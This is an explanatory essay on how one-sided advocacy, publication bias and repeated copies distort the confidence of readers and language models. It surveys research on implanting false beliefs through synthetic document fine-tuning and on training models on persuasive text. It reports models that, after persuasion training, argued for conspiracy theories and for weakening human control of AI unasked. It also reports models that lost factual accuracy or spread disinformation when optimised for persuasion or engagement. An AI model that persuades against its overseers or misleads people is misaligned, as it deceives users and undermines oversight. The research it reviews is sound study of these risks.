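An advocate for a ban then writes a page that describes the twelve positive studies accurately and leaves out the other eight. A reader who takes the page at face value computes $1.5^{12}$, or about 130 to 1, and ends up at 99%. Another reader, who knows that twenty studies exist and that the page shows only positives, can infer that the missing eight were null and returns to 84%.

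The correction depends on knowing how many studies were run. The same twelve positives would leave the reader at 50% if scientists had run 24 studies, and at 8% if they had run 30. Readers rarely know the total, but they may know roughly how strongly publication favors positive results. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula for this case. If null results are published at a tenth of the rate of positive ones, about 94% of published results will be positive when the harm is real and 87% when it isn't. Each published positive then multiplies the odds by only 1.08, and twelve of them with no published nulls leave the reader at 71%.

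A rate of one tenth is realistic in some fields. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative and another 5 as positive. In one run of Nissen and colleagues' model with selection this strong, a false claim was likely to become accepted as fact even though the community initially gave it a 10% chance of being true.

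The reader who arrives at 99% has done the arithmetic correctly. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves, for a similar model, that under Bayes' rule, someone who believes the choice of what to display is unrelated to what the evidence shows should take the displayed evidence at face value. Statisticians have disagreed about whether to adjust for selection. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), the main view until recently was that a Bayesian needn't, because the calculation already uses all the data. That reasoning works for someone who has all twenty results and chooses which to discuss, but not for someone who has seen only the twelve that an advocate picked.

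### Counting one study ten times

Repetition causes a separate error. Suppose a reader sees all twenty results, but one of the positive studies appears ten times because newspapers and campaign sites repeated it. If the reader counts every appearance as a new study, they get 21 positives and 8 nulls, and a probability of 99.5%. This distorts their confidence slightly more than hiding all eight nulls did.

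Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because these articles were only about 28% of a larger collection and the search missed any matches in the rest.

A retelling can still be worth something if it adds information, as when a second team reanalyzes the same patients. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard result for $k$ reports whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$. Under simple assumptions, they are worth

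$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent reports. Ten exact copies ($\rho = 1$) count as one report, and ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8. A rule of counting each source once can therefore throw away real evidence. When Shao and colleagues gave this rule to Claude Opus 5.5 on problems where a source's three reports had independent errors, the model followed it in all 744 cases and its answers moved further from the correct probability.

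Some models treat copies of a claim as confirmations when they read them in a prompt. Metales and colleagues tested this with false claims about invented people. The small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only slightly more with the reprints, and none when the prompt included a note that they came from a single wire story. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used real web pages on controversial questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. In all four models tested, paraphrases of one opposing page overturned the model's answer more often (70–77% of the time) than distinct opposing pages did (63–68%).

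Newer models aren't always better at accounting for whether reports are independent. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), the independence of the reports shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points but shifted those of the later GPT-6 Sol by less than one.

These tests measure how models read text, and training on repeated text may affect them differently. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Repetition raised belief, but far more slowly than if each document had multiplied the odds by 1.5. The experiment didn't compare retellings with independent reports, so it can't show whether the model distinguishes them.

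### What predicting the next word rewards

In pretraining, the model's only task is to predict the next token of each page. Suppose a share $f$ of the pages that answer the question "Does the preservative harm people?" say yes, and the model gives "yes" a probability of $p$. Its average penalty is

$$-f\log p-(1-f)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = f$. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, but the outcome it scores is what the page says. If 99 of every 100 pages say yes, the best prediction is 99%, whatever the preservative does. The training procedure makes the model calibrated to its corpus. When the eight null studies are missing from the corpus, nothing in the penalty corrects for their absence.

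Next-word prediction seems to filter out some errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 59% of the probability, where 50% would mean matching the corpus. When the errors all followed one false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution, though in a separate test models did favour it over one false rule. Advocates' omissions all favour the same side, so they resemble the errors that follow one rule more than the random ones. The comparison is loose, because a page that omits studies contains no wrong answer to filter.

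It is also uncertain how closely a language model resembles the Bayesian reader. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews evidence that small models can come close to the correct probabilities in controlled tasks, but stresses that no theorem extends this to ordinary text. The 84% is therefore a standard for judging a model's answer, and doesn't describe how the model reaches it.

Allowing for selective evidence would reduce a model's training loss only if it helped the model predict other text. The model could learn to do this from text such as systematic reviews that include the null studies, registries of unpublished trials, and articles about publication bias. For example, a model trained on many campaign pages and on later reviews of the same subjects could predict the reviews better by learning that campaign pages overstate their case.

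In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on definitions of those names, together with questions and answers about the people. One random tag always marked correct definitions and another always marked wrong ones. In a second round of training, the model absorbed new definitions more fully if they carried the tag that had marked correct ones. The effect was small but grew with model size.

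Learning to discount an advocate is harder than learning to discount the wrong definitions in that experiment. Those definitions contradicted other training text, but the advocate's twelve studies are real, and even-handed reviews will describe them in the same way. A model that learns to give more weight to text that agrees with other documents may therefore give more weight to the advocate's text. To discount it, the model would have to learn to associate a style of writing with studies that the writing leaves out.

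Fully trained assistants can discount motivated sources to some extent, but this ability seems fragile. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told models how much a speaker would earn from a recommendation and how close the speaker was to the listener. Models without extended reasoning adjusted their trust roughly as a rational listener would (correlations above 0.78). On transcripts of 300 real YouTube sponsorships, the correlation fell below 0.2.

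A model can also stay confident when evidence is missing. In *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), GPT-3.5 was given a supporting explanation with each science question. Deleting about half of the explanation's sentences cut the model's accuracy from 84% to 77%, but its stated confidence fell only from 94% to 93%. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the deletions didn't favour one side.

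### Three routes to a more confident answer

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on hundreds of pages like the advocate's, and the model then sounds more confident that the preservative is harmful. This could happen in three ways.

One-sided text may lead the model to give a higher probability to the harm being real. Or the model may copy the assertive style of campaign writing without becoming more confident in the claim.

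The remaining possibility is that the model takes on the attitudes of the kind of person who writes such pages. A model can predict text better if it can tell what sort of author wrote it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue that false statements tend to appear together, so a model that recognises one can better predict the next. They trained a very small model on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random, and it developed an internal signal separating the two cases. In that experiment, "true" meant only that a statement matched what usually appeared in the training data.

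Their evidence from real text is weaker. In a set of labelled news articles, pairs of events marked "certain-false" occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label normally marks an event that the article itself reports as not having happened, so this pattern is weak evidence about unreliable authors. They also didn't test whether training on text from one kind of author changes a model's opinions.

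The three routes predict different changes outside the training topic:

| What changes | The preservative claim | An unrelated open question, such as whether Neanderthals could speak | A related opinion, such as whether to ban additives not yet proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | Probability rises on every measure, including practical advice and forecasts of the next study | No change | A small shift, as far as the claim supports a ban |
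| Register | Bolder wording, with little change in the underlying probability | Bolder wording, whichever answer the model already favoured | The same opinion, put more forcefully |
| Author's attitudes | Probability rises, perhaps most when the question sounds like a campaigner's | Little change, unless such authors tend to have a view on it | A shift towards the campaigners' side, even on bans the training text never discussed |

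If researchers ask a model only about the preservative, they can hardly tell whether it has become more confident in the original claim or has adopted the campaigners' attitudes. A better test would add a question on which campaigners would be reassuring, such as whether a natural substitute is safe. If the model has adopted their attitudes, it should become more confident that the substitute is safe. If only its tone has changed, it should state its existing view of the substitute more boldly. If only its confidence in the original claim has risen, its view of the substitute should hardly change.

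A model could copy a stated confidence of "95%" from assertive writing, so researchers also need to measure confidence through token probabilities or choices that depend on the claim. They could test the effect of register directly by training models on texts that make the same claim in different ways. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) varies prompts in this way, separating how certain the speaker sounds from tone and from whether the knowledge is first-hand.

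More than one of these routes may operate at once, or none may. A model can learn to predict campaign pages by becoming more confident in the claim only when it is continuing such a page. It might still answer a neutral question as an assistant exactly as it did before that training.

### Does a balanced corpus solve the problem?

A developer might argue that one-sided pages do no harm if the corpus as a whole is balanced, because campaigners and industry cancel each other out. This can happen in the twenty-study example. If campaigners describe the twelve positive studies and a trade group describes the eight null ones, a reader who combines the two has all the evidence and arrives at 84%. Naphade's results offer some support for this argument. When the prompt already contained a page from each side, models changed their answers less often, and in the largest openly available model tested,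 paraphrases lost much of their extra influence.

The argument holds only if the two sides together report all the evidence and the reader recognises retellings. Suppose websites repeat each of the twenty studies ten times. The corpus is as balanced as before, but any lead one side had in studies is now ten times larger in pages, so a reader who counts every page as a study gets odds of $1.5^{40}$, or about 11 million to 1.

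If a corpus had equal numbers of pages on each side, a model that simply matched it would give the claim 50%, although the evidence supports a probability of 84%. This is false balance. One page per study wouldn't fix it either. Twelve of the twenty studies found harm, so the model would then give the claim 60%. Learning to predict pages doesn't directly train a model to convert the share of studies that found harm into the probability that the harm is real.

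An evenly split corpus may not make a model sound unsure. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on statements about settled facts, such as the capital of France. When half the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 27–33% of the time, up from 5–9% when a tenth were false. The share of ambiguous answers, which matched neither the true nor the false answer, stayed roughly flat, so the models mostly switched from one definite answer to another. A model can split its probability evenly between two answers and still state whichever one it produces as fact.

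The same experiment suggests that measuring balance over the whole of training could be misleading, because a balanced pretraining corpus may give little protection against one-sided text that comes later. The correct facts had presumably appeared many times in the models' original pretraining data. When the new text was entirely false, the models' preferences still began to shift after roughly 100,000 tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. However, the experiment contradicted settled facts, which is different from arguing one side of an open question, and its largest model had only 7 billion parameters.

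Including both sides of a dispute in the training text doesn't make the text less assertive. If campaigners write that a preservative "is poisoning us" and a trade group replies that it "is completely safe", their claims may offset each other, but both teach the model to write without hedges. It is therefore reasonable to argue that a balanced corpus keeps advocacy from distorting the probability the model assigns to a claim, provided the corpus contains all the evidence and the model combines it properly. The argument is much weaker when applied to how confidently the model writes.

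### When confidence should rise

One-sided text can also make a model's confidence more accurate. Suppose a model's earlier training text covered only the eight null studies. If the model took them at face value, it would put the probability of harm at about 4%. When the advocate's page then supplies the twelve positive studies, the model should raise its estimate to 84%, because the page contains exactly the evidence that the model lacked.

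A rise in confidence therefore does not by itself show that advocacy has misled a model. Suppose a model had encountered no studies on the question before it was trained on the twelve positive ones. Moving from 50% to 71% would be the correct response to the published evidence, given the tenfold selection described earlier, while moving to 99% would ignore that selection. Researchers can judge the change only if they know what evidence the page contains and what the model had already learned. As a benchmark, they can train a second copy of the model on an even account of all twenty studies. Any confidence beyond that copy's would be due to the omissions or the tone, and the clean experiment described earlier would separate the two.

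The correct change in confidence can also differ between the parts of a claim. If all twelve positive studies followed factory workers who handled large amounts of the preservative, they would support the claim that high exposure is harmful much more strongly than the claim that the amounts in food are harmful. A model that became as confident about the amounts in food as the studies justify for high exposure would be overconfident.

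## Experiments that teach a model a claim through documents

The best-studied way to change what a model treats as true is synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers have one language model write thousands of documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, then train a second model on them. AI safety researchers use the technique to build models with known false beliefs, for example to test whether auditors can find them. Here, "belief" means only that a model behaves as though the claim were true. The documents are as one-sided as advocacy text, but the planted claims in these experiments were false rather than contested, so any conclusion drawn from the results about advocacy on open questions is an inference.

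### Planting a claim

The most thorough tests come from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). For each claim, the researchers started with a description, often several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true. A language model then proposed types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them once. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Its description cited a 2018 discovery, an analysis of 14 million trades and a brain-scanning study, all invented.

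These documents can cite fabricated studies as evidence, which honest advocacy can't do. If the studies were real, they would support the claim, so a reader who took the documents at face value would be right to become more confident. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of insistence from the effect of apparent evidence.

Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available assistant from Meta, on one claim at a time. Each run used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model was more likely to bring up the planted claim when answering loosely related questions. For comparison, the researchers also put each claim in the system prompt (instructions that come before a conversation). They also tried editing facts directly in the model's parameters, but this mostly failed.

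They planted 24 claims, which they sorted into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Claims | Example | Behaviour after training | Strictest test of the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Adopted in many answers, but fragile under scrutiny | Mostly distinguishable from true claims |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Adopted, and mostly kept under pressure | Mostly distinguishable from true claims |
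| Events before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Adopted, and mostly kept under pressure | 3 of 5 indistinguishable from true claims |
| Events after it ended | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect | Adopted, though the untrained model often gave the same answer | All indistinguishable from true claims |

### How deep the belief went

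Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would use a planted claim in other tasks or only repeat it. After planting the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained model used the planted temperature in tasks like these, as did a model that had only read the claim in its system prompt.

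The two models differed more when challenged. The researchers told each model it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often gave the claim up. The trained model usually kept it, and sometimes defended it with details from the documents. Egregious claims were the exception. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

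In Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, no method of extending the reasoning consistently reduced belief in the false claim. The model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Search results that contradicted the claim reduced belief substantially, but results that supported it also swayed the model that had not been trained on the documents. An assistant that looks things up may therefore depend less on one-sided training text and more on what its search returns.

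The researchers examined the model's internal activations with probes, which are simple classifiers that separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained new probes to find any signal that separated true from false across many topics. These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods as false, including the subtle ones.

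The model may still have believed a claim that was caught this way. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up on this difference. If they are right, the documents' tone affected how the model represented the claim, even when it had little effect on the model's answers.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a different internal check on Qwen3-8B, which measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's intermediate activations. A model trained on one falsehood still showed this signal for other false claims, but not for the one it had learned.

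These tests don't settle what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model might be playing a role, or might treat a claim as true only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues tested for role-play by telling a model that hadn't been trained on the false claims to pretend they were true. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, this model dropped subtle claims and false recent events much more often than the trained model did. Role-play therefore explains those results poorly, though the gravity example shows that context can still matter.

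None of these results measures expressed confidence. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the planted claim or the true fact, and the researchers discarded answers it labelled ambiguous. An answer that called 450°F "probably" right would count the same as one that called it "definitely" right, and an answer that weighed both temperatures might not count. A belief rate of 80% means that 80% of the answers the judge could classify favoured the planted claim, not that the model gave the claim a probability of 80%.

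### Which features of the documents mattered

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. This fits the much lower belief rates described earlier for Qwen3-8B, which was trained on at most 500 documents per claim. The threshold doesn't carry over to pretraining, because half the text in these runs concerned a single claim, while 10,000 campaign pages would be a tiny share of a pretraining corpus.

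When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but repeated a smaller set of documents, belief in the more plausible claims stayed about the same. Belief in an egregious claim, about a fictitious programming custom, fell from 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 documents many times instead of 40,000 once. For a plausible claim, repeating a few thousand documents may therefore work as well as using a much larger collection.

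Using a wider range of prompts to write the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000, hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it much more likely to use the claim in indirect tasks. Researchers who asked only direct questions would miss this effect. A campaign that makes the same case in leaflets, opinion pieces and interviews might therefore influence a model's practical advice more than one that keeps rewording a single page.

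The closest thing to a test of tone was a comparison of revised drafts. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the underlying description in places, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". A language model then revised them, focusing on a different quality each time. Making the documents more consistent or more direct substantially increased belief in the claim, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

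Advocates also keep to one message and state it plainly, which is some reason to expect advocacy-toned text to shift a model more than hedged text would. But a vague document gives less information about the claim as well as sounding less certain, and no revision of the drafts changed only the hedging. A writer can be both cautious and direct, as in "three of the four trials found a small benefit".

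Slocum and colleagues found that changing who appeared to be speaking in their documents made no clear difference to the model's belief. They rewrote the finished documents with famous real people and institutions, with believable invented ones, or with none. Replacing technical language with lay language lowered belief on some tests, most of all on one where the model reads detailed descriptions of the true and false versions and chooses which is right. Those descriptions are technical, and the lay rewrites were often more generic, so the drop may have had little to do with the documents sounding less authoritative.

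### Would disputed science be easy to plant?

How strongly the model believed a claim after training depended heavily on how plausible it had found the claim beforehand. Before training, the researchers gave the model two-option questions and recorded the probability it put on the false answer. That probability predicted the later belief rate fairly well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests, so it accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were much weaker predictors.

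Part of that relationship exists before training, because a claim the model already half accepted starts with a higher score and would keep it even if the documents had no effect. Prior plausibility therefore predicts the final score better than it predicts how much the documents changed the score.

Disputed scientific claims resemble the classes that were easy to teach. Basic science doesn't rule out plastic in the brain or a small cancer risk from bacon, so a model has no firm knowledge for one-sided text to overcome. Disputed claims are closest to the subtle class, whose claims were about Roman concrete, children's dreams, neural networks, traders and the ground beneath the Antarctic ice. If a claim's plausibility determines how easily a model learns it, a few thousand consistent and direct documents could probably make a model treat a contested claim as settled.

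That conclusion is tentative because the planted claims were false, whereas a disputed claim is often partly warranted. A model's earlier training data will contain real support for the sound part, which could make the whole claim easier to plant. The data will also contain rebuttals, which could make it harder. For example, critics have published specific objections to the measurements of plastic in the brain, but nobody had reason to write a rebuttal of methane-absorbing concrete. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

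The synthetic documents were also far more consistent than real campaign pages, which quote different figures, emphasise different harms and sometimes contradict each other. Consistency was among the features that mattered most. And an experiment that sorts answers into "true" and "false" can't show whether a model's credence in an open claim would rise from 40% to a justified 60% or to an unjustified 95%.

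### When a source's reputation counts

The finding on credibility seems to conflict with the earlier experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which a model absorbed new definitions more fully if they carried a tag that had marked correct ones. In that experiment, tags that were right only half the time made no difference, but when tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the "reliable" tag more than correct ones with the "unreliable" tag.

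On one test, though, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, so the model may have learned mainly to discount the bad source. The effect also disappeared when the definition gave the famous person's name before the made-up one. The researchers used artificial data and had no firm explanation for the effect.

The most likely reason for the conflict is that Krasheninnikov's team taught the model which source to trust, using thousands of examples in which the tag predicted the right answer. Slocum and colleagues put a respected name into a document, but their training did not reward the model for treating that name as a sign of accuracy. Ordinary pretraining does little to teach a model which sources to trust. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that pretraining text usually comes without any record of its source, so a model has to tell sources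 apart mainly by superficial features of style.

Slocum's large document sets could also have hidden a small effect like Krasheninnikov's. After 40,000 documents, belief in the more plausible claims was already high, which left little room for a famous institution to raise it. Repeating the credibility test with about 2,000 documents, when belief is only starting to form, would be a fairer comparison.

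*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that when a prompt contained competing claims, models clearly favored sources with better reputations, even when they could decline to answer. The prompts showed the two claims and their sources side by side in a table. During training, a model usually processes one document at a time, without the competing claim beside it. An assistant may therefore rate a health agency above a pressure group when a prompt includes both, and still have learned a good deal from the pressure group's pages in training.

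### Labels that training ignores

Developers could keep advocacy text in the training data and label it. Slocum and colleagues tested a strong version of this by placing a notice at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones, even though models easily recognised the notice and judged the documents false when asked directly whether they were trustworthy.

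Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same with Qwen3-8B. The documents began and ended with warnings that their contents were fictional. After training, Penman asked Qwen3-8B about the claims without showing it the documents, and a language model judged whether each answer treated the claim as false. The table gives the share of answers that did.

| What the documents described | Labelled as fiction | No label |
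|---|---|---|
| The singer Ed Sheeran winning the 2024 Olympic 100 metres | 22% | 22% |
| An invented dentist in Portland | 0% | 30% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented people and things | 12% | 7% |

The labelled figures average about 9%. The remaining answers accepted the claims or made no sense, so this doesn't mean the model believed the claims 91% of the time. The labels helped little. The labelled average is even below the unlabelled one, mainly because of the dentist test, where the unlabelled figure had a margin of error of 20 percentage points. Penman's remedy, which alters the training updates instead of the text, raised the average to about 91%.

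Penman suggests that the label may have little influence because it contains far fewer tokens than the document. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting the whole document, most of which describes the claim as fact. Penman also cites work by Mayne and colleagues that found a similar problem with behaviour. A model trained on examples of bad behaviour labelled "forbidden" picked up the behaviour nearly as often as one trained on unlabelled examples.

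A notice such as "This page is from a campaign group and leaves out contrary studies" would therefore probably do little to stop a model from learning the page's conclusion. Slocum's notices worked least well on plausible claims, and disputed claims resemble plausible ones. "One-sided" is also a milder warning than "false". A developer could instead add the omitted studies, which would give the model contrary evidence that the warnings in these experiments did not provide.

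Telling a model to pretend that a claim was true kept it from believing the claim. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt called the claim false and gave this instruction. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the planted answer. The same instruction worked only partly when they attached it to documents. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A model might likewise learn to write like a campaigner without becoming more confident as an assistant, although campaign pages don't include an instruction to pretend.

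### Whether a planted claim spreads

If one-sided text changes a model's credence in a claim, the change should also reach whatever follows from that claim. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a direct test on two small Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The author planted three false claims and used a probe to measure the probability that each model assigned to a set of statements:

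$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}x), \qquad \theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activations for a statement, and $\theta$ is the difference between the average activations for known true and known false statements. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

For each planted claim, the author wrote 20 statements that it made more likely, 20 that contradicted those, and 20 on unrelated subjects. A newly discovered dwarf planet, for instance, makes it more likely that schools have updated their science lessons. The average probabilities changed as follows:

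| Planted claim | Model size | The claim itself | Statements it supports | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cake-baking methods | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic that varies by place | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

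The smaller model's belief spread in the expected direction for all three claims, but its belief in unrelated statements also shifted. In the larger model, belief in unrelated statements shifted less, and only the arithmetic claim clearly spread. But Slocum's 70-billion-parameter model used planted claims in estimates several steps removed from them. The two studies measured different things, one using probes on short statements and the other using judges on full answers, so model size may not be the reason their results differ.

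Opinions may spread in a similarly limited way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that after training on liberal or conservative conversations, a model's views shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected a separate task on gender bias. A test of advocacy text should therefore include practical tasks far from the training topics, even if the effect fades on nearby opinion questions.

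The probing study also found that training on a planted falsehood made the model less confident in plainly true statements. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model's average probability was 0.90 for plainly true statements and 0.02 for plainly false ones, a gap of 0.88. After training, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, and nearly all of the change came from lower probabilities for true statements. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. Falsehood can't be the whole explanation, since the mathematics text was accurate but narrow and had a similar effect.

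This damage also appears in newer work, though larger and more varied training sets might reduce it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a test that asked models whether named people, places and things were real. The researchers measured how much higher the average probability of "real" was for real names than for invented ones. Training on a single planted fact shrank this difference. The even-handed comparison model described earlier would therefore need training text as narrow as the advocacy text. Otherwise, a general loss of the ability to tell real things from invented ones could be mistaken for an effect of tone.

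## Experiments that train a model on persuasive writing

Other researchers have trained models on text chosen for its style rather than its claims. None of them used advocacy on an open scientific question, so applying their results to microplastics or meat is an extrapolation.

### Training on harmless arguments

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to argue about harmless topics makes it argue about other things unasked. They took a published collection of 1,294 persuasive arguments about 56 mild claims, removed the 280 deceptive ones, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small assistant, to answer each claim with an argument. In the test, a simulated user rejected a claim and the model replied without any instruction to persuade. A language model then judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user of the claim. The table shows how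 often replies did so.

| Type of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial questions | 78% | 77% |

Controversial questions are the closest of these categories to disputed science, and their score stayed flat (last row). It started at 78%, so it could rise by at most 22 points, while the score for conspiracy theories could rise by 77. This limit may explain part of the flat result, but not all of it, because the score for harmless facts started at about 91% and still rose.

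The scoring is a more likely cause. It counted only arguments for the claim, a limitation that Chang and colleagues point out. If the trained model argued harder for some controversial claims and harder against others, the two changes could cancel out. The researchers describe the untrained model's answers as typically balanced, yet the judge counted 78% of its replies on controversial questions as persuasion. Perhaps the judge counted any reply that presented the opposing case to a user who had already taken a side. If so, the score would miss a change from balanced to one-sided answers, and the published examples suggest that such a change happened.

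The jump for conspiracy theories could have occurred because the model learned to disagree with people, not because it came to believe the theories. When a user condemned kidnapping and torture, the trained model called that view "deeply troubling". The researchers also didn't train a copy on balanced answers to the same 56 claims, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning in general. They tested one model with one random seed.

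Rewarding a model for successful persuasion seems riskier than training it on those arguments, which were meant to be truthful. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with about 77,000 people and 19 models. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%, but where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced factual accuracy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated competition on social media and found that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. Both results concern what a model writes, which may differ from the probability it gives to a claim.

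### The same claim in five frames

De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, built a dataset called FrameRef by changing the wording of claims while keeping their content the same. They took 191,817 short claims that people had checked against evidence from Wikipedia and had a language model restate each one in five frames: authoritative, consensus, emotional, prestige and sensationalist. For example, one restatement attributed "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas" to a "widely recognized authority", and another called it "widely acknowledged". A second model filtered out the 8% of restatements that it classified as changing the claim.

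The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to label claims as supported or refuted, always with the correct answer. To make a copy more gullible towards one frame, they weakened the correction for mistakes on false claims in that frame. Each training example $i$ had the weight

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 0.3 & \text{if the claim is false and in the target frame}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model was therefore learning to judge framed claims, with less correction in one frame, rather than to write in that style. The table shows how much the average probability each copy gave to "supported" when the claim was false differed from that of a copy with full correction throughout.

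| Frame with weaker correction | False claims in that frame | False claims in plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | +0.053 | +0.056 |
| Consensus | +0.018 | +0.014 |
| Emotional | −0.019 | −0.027 |
| Prestige | +0.024 | +0.023 |
| Sensationalist | +0.033 | +0.035 |

Most of the copies seem to have become slightly more likely to accept claims in general. The changes were about as large for plainly worded claims as for framed ones, although De Lima and colleagues interpret them as tied to particular frames, with some spillover.

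The copy with full correction provides better evidence about tone. It gave false claims an average probability of 0.62 in the consensus frame, 0.53 in plain wording and 0.43 in the sensationalist frame. An appeal to wide agreement may therefore raise a model's confidence in a claim, while hype lowers it. These figures are rough, because the test had only 999 claims across all the versions. The model was also right only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so it had little knowledge that could limit the effect of the wording.

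With the weaker correction, Mistral 7B instead accepted fewer false claims. Even ordinary training on 200,000 examples, with no weakening, raised the average probability that Llama gave to false claims from 0.56 to 0.75 and lowered Mistral's from 0.79 to 0.01. An effect of tone found in one model could easily reverse in another.

The evidence on human readers comes from 120 people who made 2,400 judgments without looking anything up. Framing affected how often they accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but had no clear effect on how often they accepted true ones. The effect appeared mainly among people who said they knew the topic well. These people were also more confident and worse at rejecting false claims. The evidence is fairly weak because the test treated each person's twenty judgments as independent, and because people who said they knew the topic well accepted 66% of false claims even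 in plain wording.

### Training on everyday reactions

A model might also pick up the writer's attitude from a text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this with beliefs about the self. They had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone who believed they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or believed the opposite of one of these. They then trained each copy of a model on about 343 reactions written from one belief. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of these reactions.

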